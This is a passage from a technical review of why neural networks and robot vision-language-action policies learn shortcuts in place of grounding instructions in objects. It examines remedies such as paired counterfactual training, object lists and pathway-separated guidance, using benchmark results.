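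Observations of larger networks fit this order but don't prove that it is general. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews experiments in which networks first learned differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and later more complicated patterns. The review also includes a caution that the real bias may be toward patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data, which happen to be simple. In the cup example, the link between "red" and left is both simple and frequent, so the example can't distinguish between the two accounts.

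Networks can have an extreme preference for the easier feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues that joined a picture of a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, and a 1 to a truck. Either half identified the class perfectly, but the trained networks used only the digit. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles didn't change this. The 2026 paper nevertheless found networks that use the vehicles, so ordinary training leaves the harder feature unused even though a network could use it.

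Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such choices by treating learning as compression. A learner minimizes the total length of two descriptions, one of its rule and one of whatever the rule leaves unexplained in the data. It moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when this shortens the second description by more than it lengthens the first.

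Suppose, with invented numbers, that each memorised entry takes 5 bits and the grounded rule takes 100. The word rule has two entries, so it takes 10. If the cups never trade places, the word rule explains every demonstration, and the grounded rule always needs more bits, however much data there is. If the cups trade places in 5% of demonstrations, the word rule leaves about 0.29 bits unexplained per demonstration, so the grounded rule needs fewer bits in total after about 315 demonstrations. But memorising four combinations takes only 20 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, so it soon beats both. With 30 layouts, memorising takes 60 entries, or 300 bits, and the grounded rule is the best choice once there are enough demonstrations.

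Kasetty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks shifted their reliance from one feature to another in the order their theory predicts. Under their theory, limiting the data can also keep a model from learning a complex, unreliable cue, contrary to the usual advice.

None of this proves what a VLA will learn. A policy built on a pretrained vision-language model may already match names to objects fairly well, which would make the grounded rule easier to learn than for a network trained from scratch. But the action module usually is trained from scratch, and it has to learn to use that match. Simplicity may also not be the only reason models learn shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models also tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier, and sometimes even when the shortcut isn't easier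 to learn. The policy receives the word "red" without noise but gets the cup's position through a camera, so noise and simplicity both favour the word rule.

### What happens when a remedy covers only some shortcuts

The clearest evidence of one shortcut growing as another shrinks comes from outside instruction following. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) repeated part of Li and colleagues' Whac-A-Mole test, in which the background and an added object both predict the type of car. One method trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It closed the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 percentage points. Even so, accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training.

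Alavi also works out when this should happen in a simplified linear model. An image contains one relevant feature and several shortcuts, each of which agrees with the label in most training examples. Given the label, the features are independent of one another. Some of the shortcuts are "covered", meaning that the developer has edited the training images so that these cues vary at random. The influence of each remaining feature is its salience:

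*salience = log (share of examples in which the feature is right / share in which it is wrong)*

The model classifies an image correctly when the relevant feature and the uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label have more total salience than the uncovered shortcuts that disagree with it.

For example, suppose a bird's visible shape indicates the correct label in 90% of training images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. Their saliences are about 2.2, 2.9 and 2.2. In an image with a misleading background but a helpful watermark, the shape and watermark together outweigh the background by 1.5, so the model labels it correctly. If edits then cover the watermark, the background outweighs the shape by 0.7, and the model mislabels the same image.

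In this calculation, the model's weight on the background is the same before and after the remedy. The watermark had been making up for errors the background caused, and it no longer does once it is covered. A tester who disrupts the background would therefore see success fall further than before and conclude that reliance had moved from the watermark to the background. Measured reliance on the background has risen, but the model didn't learn to use it more. Disrupting both cues together before the remedy would show how much the model was already using the background.

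Removing a shortcut could also change what the model learns. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, a strong shortcut holds back the learning of the relevant feature. It might hold back a weaker shortcut in the same way, in which case removing the strong one before training would let the model learn the weaker one more strongly. They didn't study two competing shortcuts, so this is only a conjecture.

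Alavi proves that covering one shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group in the linear model, although it can harm particular groups of images. The model gets every group right once the relevant feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so it isn't necessary to cover every shortcut.

Tests on deep networks mostly agreed. In one, Alavi pasted birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark, with the same correlations of 95% and 90%. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy started at 66.5% and rose to 93.4% when edits covered the background, 85.8% when they covered the watermark, and 98.2% when they covered both.

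A harder test used photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, each right 95% of the time: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Alavi trained networks with each of the 16 possible sets of covered cues. Of the statistically significant accuracy changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Covering a helpful cue while another cue was misleading lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points. Contrary to prediction, further edits also lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups whose misleading cues were all covered. The animals were hard to recognise in these images, and the helpful cues had let the network classify images correctly even when it failed to recognise the animal.

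Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer weaker evidence in *MiMu*. They trained classifiers on images in which the background, a watermark or both could predict the object, then tested them on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Classifiers trained with the background cue did worst, those trained with the watermark did best, and those trained with both were in between. They infer that eliminating one shortcut may make a model rely more heavily on a stronger one. But they compared training sets with different cues and did not remove a cue from a model that was using both.

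Edits can also go wrong. Alavi asks how many bad edits a validator, the program or person that decides whether an edit preserved the relevant content, can let through. In the cup example, a bad edit would fail to swap the cups even though the stored movement is the one for swapped cups. The demonstration would then show the robot reaching for the wrong cup, which contradicts the grounded rule.

In the linear model, the tolerable share of bad edits is

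*δ\* = (p − q) / (2p − 1)*

where *p* is how often the relevant feature is right and *q* is how often the uncovered shortcuts are right when they all agree with one another. If *p* is 95% and one uncovered shortcut is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 5.6%. With every shortcut covered, *q* is 50% and the limit rises to 50%. An incomplete remedy is therefore much less tolerant of errors.

The bird experiment showed the same difference. When edits covered only the background, letting through 5% of images with the wrong bird cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted limits of 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both cues covered, but these were too high. A correction for the unequal numbers of land and water birds, derived after the results were known, lowered the limits to 3% and 21%, which fit the results better.

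The analysis only partly applies to robots that follow instructions. A watermark is irrelevant to the type of bird, so a developer can vary it without changing the label. But the word "red" helps determine the right movement, so a developer can't randomise it without changing that movement, and has to vary where the cup stands instead. Alavi's additive model can't represent a correct answer that depends jointly on the word and the layout, so it describes competition between shortcuts better than it describes how grounding is learned.

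### Penalties that shift weight between features

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, is a common general remedy for shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show how it can increase a model's dependence on a shortcut. Their analysis assumes a linear model with three kinds of input: features known to cause the outcome, causes nobody has identified, and shortcuts. The penalty applies to both the unidentified causes and the shortcuts, because the developer can't tell them apart.

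Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unidentified causes, and the shortcut happens to equal that sum in training. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights. Putting a weight of 1 on each cause gives a penalty of 2, while putting a weight of 1 on the shortcut alone gives a penalty of 1, so the L1 penalty moves all the weight to the shortcut. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, so it spreads the weight across all three, with two thirds on the shortcut and one third on each cause.

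Hong and colleagues found both patterns in simulations with two known causes, two unidentified ones and a shortcut correlated with them. Both penalties made the predictions depend more on the shortcut than they did without regularisation. The L2 result is hard to reconcile with a proposition in the same work that such a penalty never increases the shortcut's weight. The cup example suggests a similar risk, since a policy could rely on one word alone instead of using it together with the cup's position, as grounding requires. Nobody has tested whether a weight penalty has this effect in a robot policy.

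The penalties worked in some cases. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, which were not penalised, all the methods removed it from the linear model, though not from a neural network. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicted the class in training and the opposite class in testing, a suitable penalty also reduced reliance on the shortcut. On a language task in which negation words predicted contradiction, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also harmed prediction. A method that penalised each feature according to its estimated causal effect did best in the simulations, but Hong and colleagues gave it a near-zero estimate for the shortcut, which a developer could do only after identifying the shortcut.

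### Rival explanations

Policies might fail to ground instructions for reasons unrelated to which rules fit the data. For example, their visual features might be too weak to find the object. If so, better features should help even with the same demonstrations, and errors should be most common among objects or layouts that look alike.

Some evidence supports this. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the object suite's scenes from front to back, success in the original layout fell from 94% to 24%. The two layouts looked similar to the camera but required different movements, so the mirrored scenes contradicted the lookup without giving the policy a clear visual cue to use instead. Shifting the mirrored objects made the layouts easier to tell apart, and success rose to 97%. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a real arm, pi-0.5 often confused new objects of similar colour, such as an eggplant and grapes.

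But pi-0.5 often tracks the wrong object accurately, whereas weak vision would be expected to cause scattered or clumsy errors. In the navigation experiments, replacing the visual features also barely changed which words the agents used. The tests are feasible, since a scripted program that knew the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 new requests in the object suite, where pi-0.5 succeeded in 11%.

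Another explanation is that the pretrained model could ground words but lost the ability during robot training. If so, protecting its weights should preserve grounding even with the same demonstrations. Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit from protection alone, and Chen and colleagues' results are mixed. With exchanged objects, a version of pi-0.5 with a frozen language model did better in all four suites than the official, fully fine-tuned version (for example, 38% against 18% in the object suite). It was still far below its ordinary success. With new requests in the spatial suite, it did much worse than the official version (22% against 53%). The two versions also differed in other training details. Lost grounding is probably part of the explanation for pi-0, whose attention to moved objects disappeared during general robot training.

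Another possible cause is the use of benchmarks to select policies. If developers keep whichever policy scores highest and the benchmark never requires grounding, selection doesn't favour grounded policies. If so, using a test with moved objects to choose among finished policies would improve grounding without any change to their training. Chen and colleagues' policies differ enough for this choice to matter. In the object suite, the policy trained on a quarter of the demonstrations and the one trained on all of them both succeeded in about 98% of ordinary trials, but with exchanged objects they succeeded in 39.6% and 23.8% of trials, respectively. Developers can only select from the policies that training produces, so this explanation adds to the account based on surviving rules and doesn't replace it.

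Only the surviving-rules account predicts that a remedy will improve the use of only those words whose link to a place or movement it has broken. Chen and colleagues trained pi-0.5 on mirrored scenes from all four suites, in which the same destination word went with different places. In the spatial suite, every instruction named the same black bowl. When they changed the destination in those instructions, their version completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the official version. When they changed the name of the object, both versions still picked up the bowl.

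Weak vision or a damaged language model would not obviously affect one word and spare the other. But the comparison covers only one training run, and the retrained policy had a frozen language model, while the official version did not. It is also easier to stop going to the old destination than to reach the new one, so the 3 of 30 result shows that the robot stopped following the old rule, not that it had learned to find the place the instruction named.

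## Which remedies have increased the use of the objects themselves?

Three methods published in autumn 2026 made robot arms go to named objects more often after the objects had moved. Two train a policy on many rearranged scenes, and the third changes how an already trained policy plans its movements.

### One instruction, two scenes

Chen and colleagues' equivariant counterfactual training (ECT) uses pairs of demonstrations that share an instruction but require different movements. For example, the arm reaches left when the soup is on the left and right when it is on the right. A policy that has learned one place for "soup" gets one demonstration in each pair wrong. CAST instead keeps the picture the same and changes the instruction.

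To make the second demonstration in simulation, the researchers mirror or shift the objects and transform the gripper's path to match. A controller then drives the simulated arm along the new path, and the demonstration goes into the training set only if the arm completes the task. Each update trains on both halves of a pair:

*ECT loss = imitation loss on the original demonstration + imitation loss on its counterpart*

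Each term is the ordinary loss, so ECT adds no objective. Pairing may help because an update that only strengthened the link between "soup" and "left" would lower one term and raise the other, but Chen and colleagues leave the explanation open. The benefit could also come partly from the even mix of old and new scenes that pairing guarantees, or from the two halves sharing the random noise from which pi-0.5 starts planning.

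Three versions of pi-0.5 were trained to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the pairing. The first used only the original demonstrations, the second used the original and new demonstrations sampled independently, and the third used the same enlarged set sampled in pairs. All three kept the language model frozen and had the same number of updates and examples per update. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The long suite, LIBERO's fourth, contains two-step tasks.

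| Suite | Objects exchanged: original data | Objects exchanged: new data added | Objects exchanged: new data in pairs | New request: original data | New request: new data added | New request: new data in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| Object | 38.3 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 23.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 40.7 | 35.7 |
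| Long | 12.7 | 29.5 | 34.7 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 22.5 |

Average success with exchanged objects rose from 36% to 56% after training on the new data, and to 59% when pairing was added. Success on new requests rose from 21% to 30% with the new data, but only to 28% with pairing. The new data therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Pairing added 2 to 5 points on three suites in the exchange test, but results there could vary by several points between training runs. Ordinary success stayed above 92% in every suite.

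Pairing had a larger effect on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, whose original demonstrations include the same instructions in differently arranged scenes. Pairing those demonstrations, without adding any, raised the share of five-task sequences that the robot completed from 58% to 76%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The distances between layouts make it unlikely that the retrained policy passed the exchange test by memorising the mirrored layouts. For the object suite, the typical test layout was 6.4 cm from the nearest original layout, averaged over the objects, and 28.5 cm from the nearest mirrored or shifted one. A policy that copied the movement from the most similar training layout would therefore copy from an original layout, reach for the wrong object and fail most trials, but the retrained policy succeeded in 71%. The policy may compare layouts in some other way,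 though, for example by attending to only part of the scene.

Training on a wider variety of suites also seems to help. As the previous section described, mirrored scenes from the object suite alone hardly helped with exchanged objects. Even without mirrored scenes, a policy trained on all four suites succeeded in 38% of trials with exchanged objects, while one trained on the object suite alone never did. The researchers also trained different weights in the two policies, so the extra suites may not explain the whole difference.

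### The same number of demonstrations on a real robot

Chen and colleagues also tested ECT on a real UR5e arm, training each of three policies on 400 hand-guided demonstrations. The table held a Coke can, a coffee can, a milk candy, a purple cube and a box to put them in. One policy trained on 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. The other two trained on 25 per object in each of four layouts, one with pairing and one without.

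| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| All objects and the box in new places | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| White coffee can in new places | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Coke and coffee cans exchanged | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

The test in which every object was moved from its place in training is close to the grounding test proposed at the start of this report. Four objects were on the table, and the instructions differed only in the object's name. A policy that had memorized one place for each word would fail, and one that always took the same object would be right a quarter of the time. The difference between 30 and 35 successes is small enough to be chance, but the difference between 3 and 30 is not.

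The exchange test checks for a subtler shortcut. A policy could recognise the layout from the box and the other objects, then recall where the named can stood, but in this test it would go to the wrong can. One of the mirrored layouts matched the exchanged one, so the researchers trained new versions of the two four-layout policies without that layout. Both still usually found the right can. But the study covers only four objects and a change of container colour or can colour, so it shows grounding of a very small vocabulary.

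### What the new scenes did not teach

ECT improved the policy's use of words almost only when the objects or places they name had varied in training. In the spatial suite, where every instruction names the same bowl, the retrained policy still picked up the bowl when asked for another object, and success on new requests stayed at 22%.

Retraining made the policy only slightly more responsive to verbs. When Chen and colleagues changed the verb in the goal suite, the official pi-0.5 still completed the original task in 85% of trials, and the retrained version did so in 67%. Mirroring a scene moves the bowl and the cabinet but doesn't show the robot a second thing to do with the bowl, so the policy had little reason to learn the difference between verbs.

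Changing the required movement only helps if the policy can see which movement is required. Front-to-back mirroring cut ordinary success in the object suite to 24% because the policy couldn't see this, so developers need to check how rearranged scenes look in the camera image before adding them.

Familiar behaviour still made up 47% of the 381 trials with changed instructions or scenes, but the share in which the robot did roughly what the change required rose from 27% to 48%. That share was 75% in the object suite, but only 27% in the goal suite and 28% in the long suite. GR00T-N1.7 also improved unevenly. A version trained on the new data from all four suites succeeded in 38% of exchange trials in the spatial suite, up from 1%, but in only 7% in the object suite, up from none. The official GR00T versions had each trained on one suite, so the wider training may explain some of this improvement.

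### Giving the policy a list of objects

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) vary the scenes much more and also change what the policy receives. They cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing, and attach each phase to the object it concerns. If the bowl moves 20 cm and turns 90 degrees, the gripper's path for grasping it moves and turns with it. They replay each assembled movement in the simulator and keep it if the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training demonstrations, mostly with every object in a random place.

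A separate detector, trained on labels from the simulator, turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, so the policy doesn't have to find the objects itself. The detector finds more than 99% of the objects, with a typical position error below 3 mm. The policy also receives a summary of the whole image, a summary of the instruction and information from the wrist camera.

Singh and Kanjilal then tested whether the policy uses the list by shuffling the positions in it while keeping the camera images correct. Success on the object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This drop is more direct evidence than a high score, because shuffling would hardly affect a policy that replays remembered movements. When they moved the target by 28 cm, the policy succeeded in 86.5% of trials. Together, these results are strong evidence that the object's current position guides the arm.

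Comparisons with other policies are weaker evidence about the remedy. RageVLA averaged 72% on LIBERO-PRO, against 53% for pi-0.5, but the two differ in their data, input and architecture. On new requests, RageVLA succeeded 52% of the time. The published figure for pi-0.5 was 1%, but that was affected by the evaluation error described earlier, and a re-evaluation with the correct instructions put it at 26%.

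The object list also moves part of the grounding problem into the detector. Singh and Kanjilal didn't vary colours or textures, and in the long suite RageVLA did worst when objects changed appearance. The detector may be recognising some objects by their surface pattern. If so, the policy would follow an accurate position with the wrong name attached.

### Strengthening one effect and removing another

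Retraining may be unnecessary if a policy already locates the named object but another influence overrides that information. Zhang and colleagues found both effects in pi-0.5, where the instruction steers the arm towards the object through the image and towards the object's remembered place through a direct route. Their remedy, pathway-separated guidance (PSG), adjusts the two effects separately without changing the policy's weights.

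Pi-0.5 starts each plan from random noise and refines it in ten steps. At each step, the network calculates a velocity, *v*, which is the direction and amount by which the planned movement should change. PSG calculates this velocity twice more, each time with one connection blocked:

*grounding effect = v − v when the main camera's image tokens cannot read the nouns*

*direct effect = v − v when the movement tokens cannot read the instruction*

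*new velocity = v + a × grounding effect − b × direct effect*

Zhang and colleagues set *a* to 5, which amplifies the effect that runs through the image, and *b* to 1, which removes the direct effect entirely. The part of the plan that opens and closes the gripper keeps its original velocity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the soup has moved from the left to the right. The original velocity is 4 units to the left. It would be 5 to the left if the image tokens couldn't read "soup", so the grounding effect is 1 unit to the right. It would be only 1 to the left if the movement tokens couldn't read the instruction, so the direct effect is 3 units to the left. PSG adds 5 units to the right and removes the 3 to the left, so the velocity becomes 4 units to the right.

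Counterfactual action guidance (CAG), the method of Fang and colleagues, amplifies the instruction's entire effect. In this example, the two effects add up to 2 units to the left, so CAG would push the arm further towards the old place. The next table compares the two methods on pi-0.5, in percent. Here, CAG uses the same policy to compute the movement without an instruction. "Reached" means that the first object the gripper closed on, or touched in tasks without a grasp, was the right one.

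| Test | Pi-0.5: reached / succeeded | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects exchanged, object suite | 22.0 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 52.6 / 40.8 |
| Objects exchanged, goal suite | 75.8 / 33.2 | 66.8 / 26.6 | 87.0 / 40.8 |
| Objects exchanged, spatial suite | 90.0 / 45.2 | 90.0 / 45.8 | 90.0 / 52.4 |
| New requests, three suites | 44.6 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 50.4 / 34.3 |
| LIBERO-CF, three groups of tasks | 17.7 / 12.3 | 24.7 / 17.9 | 30.9 / 18.2 |
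| Ordinary LIBERO tasks | – / 96.7 | – / 87.7 | – / 95.2 |

PSG clearly did better than CAG with exchanged objects and lost less performance on ordinary tasks. Its advantage was smaller on new requests, and the two methods had almost the same success rate on LIBERO-CF. Amplifying the whole instruction can also work with moved objects. RSS, a related method that also retrains pi-0.5, reached the exchanged object in 78.8% of trials in the object suite, well above PSG, though it did worse than PSG in the goal suite.

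Some of PSG's reaches in the object suite could come from memory, because in five of the suite's ten tasks the exchange puts the requested object in the other familiar place. In the other five tasks, PSG raised reaching from 14.0% to 46.4%. Zhang and colleagues also chose *a* and *b* partly on trials that they later included in the results. On trials that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the trials used for that choice, reaching rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

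Both corrections increased the number of objects the policy reached. In a separate set of 200 trials, the original policy reached 42 objects. Removing the direct effect raised this to 75, amplifying the grounding effect raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105. Successes rose from 33 to 84 with both corrections, more than with either alone.

### Where guidance has nothing to amplify

PSG can only strengthen a link between name and object that the policy already has. Pi-0, whose attention doesn't follow moved objects, reached an exchanged object 6 times in 500 trials with PSG and never without it. It completed no tasks with PSG. PSG also requires a policy that plans through velocities, so it doesn't apply directly to OpenVLA-OFT, which calculates its movements in a single pass.

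The same limit applies across objects within pi-0.5. In the exchange test, PSG raised reaching from 42% to 84% for the alphabet soup and from 0% to 48% for the chocolate pudding. With PSG, pi-0.5 never reached the barbecue sauce, the ketchup or the salad dressing. Pi-0.5 doesn't reliably link the barbecue sauce's name to its bottle, so PSG had no reliable signal to amplify. Reaching an object also doesn't guarantee a good grasp. PSG raised reaching for the orange juice from 28% to 100%, but success only from 6% to 14%.

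PSG is also less reliable when the target has moved far. In the goal suite, it reached every target that had moved 20 to 30 cm, up from 55%, and half of those that had moved more than 30 cm, up from 24%. In the object suite, it reached only 17 of 246 targets that had moved more than 30 cm. To test whether the arm could make these movements, the researchers replaced the grounding effect in the goal scenes with a push towards the object's true position. The arm then reached 81% of the targets that had moved more than 30 cm, so most of the failures there came from a weak signal, not from an inability to make the movements.

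### Retraining or guidance?

Chen et al. and Zhang et al. both tested the official pi-0.5 on LIBERO-PRO and got similar starting scores, so their results are roughly comparable. The ECT version in this table trained all of the model's weights, as the official version did. The figures are success rates in percent before and after each remedy.

| Test | Retrained with ECT | Guided with PSG |
|---|---|---|
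| Objects exchanged, spatial suite | 46.6 → 72.8 | 45.2 → 52.4 |
| Objects exchanged, object suite | 18.2 → 40.8 | 16.6 → 40.8 |
| Objects exchanged, goal suite | 34.2 → 35.8 | 33.2 → 40.8 |
| New request, spatial suite | 53.0 → 53.2 | 54.8 → 55.0 |
| New request, object suite | 11.0 → 28.4 | 10.6 → 14.8 |
| New request, goal suite | 21.2 → 26.6 | 23.4 → 33.0 |

Neither remedy is consistently better. PSG's effect is easier to isolate because the weights are identical before and after, whereas the official policy and the ECT version come from separate training runs. Neither method improved performance on new requests in the spatial suite, where the instructions name one kind of bowl and distinguish the bowls by phrases such as "next to the ramekin". PSG amplifies the nouns, which may not help much when the relation between them identifies the target.

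To use ECT, a developer must produce correct demonstrations in rearranged scenes, which is easy with a simulator but laborious with a real arm, and then retrain the model. PSG requires access to the model's internal connections and takes about 0.25 seconds per plan instead of 0.16. PSG has only been tested in simulation.

ECT and PSG could be combined, though ECT may already weaken the pull that PSG removes. Fang and colleagues tried a similar combination on a real robot, adding demonstrations of rarely practised tasks and then applying CAG. CAG raised successes from 8 to 20 of 40 trials with one extra demonstration of each task, and from 22 to 30 with two, so it still helped after the data had improved.

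### Would these tests have caught another substitution?

The most obvious risk with ECT is that a policy does whichever familiar task the new words resemble, instead of the scene's usual task. The published figures allow a rough check in the goal suite, where the scene never changes. Before retraining, the robot switched to another familiar task in 37% of trials. Afterwards, it did something familiar in 61% of trials, including 25% to 37% in which it did the original task, depending on the automatic measure used. That leaves roughly 24% to 36% for other familiar tasks, so switching doesn't seem to have increased. However, the comparison is between the official policy and a version with a frozen language model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ECT.

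A policy might also start to identify objects by a single colour or pattern. When Chen and colleagues changed the objects' appearance in the object suite, the policy trained on the original data succeeded 83.5% of the time and the one trained with ECT 78.5%. The lower rate could be a sign of a new shortcut, but better grounding would also produce it, because a policy that looks for the soup can miss it when the label changes, while one that goes to a remembered place doesn't need to recognise it. A better test would add an unnamed object of the same colour as the named one and count how often the arm goes to it. None of the three studies reports such a test.

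PSG carries the opposite risk, because removing the instruction's direct effect may increase the scene's influence on where the arm goes. When Zhang and colleagues blocked both of the instruction's routes in scenes with exchanged objects, the arm still went to one of the object suite's two familiar places in 160 of 200 trials, so the picture alone has a strong influence. PSG also reduced performance on some new requests. Reaching for the butter fell from 20% to zero, and reaching for the bowl next to the ramekin fell from 46% to 26%.

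The scores don't show where the arm went instead. If it returned to the scene's usual target, PSG replaced an instruction shortcut with a scene shortcut on those requests. Zhang and colleagues' test with three distinguishable places would show where the arm went, but they ran it only on policies without guidance.
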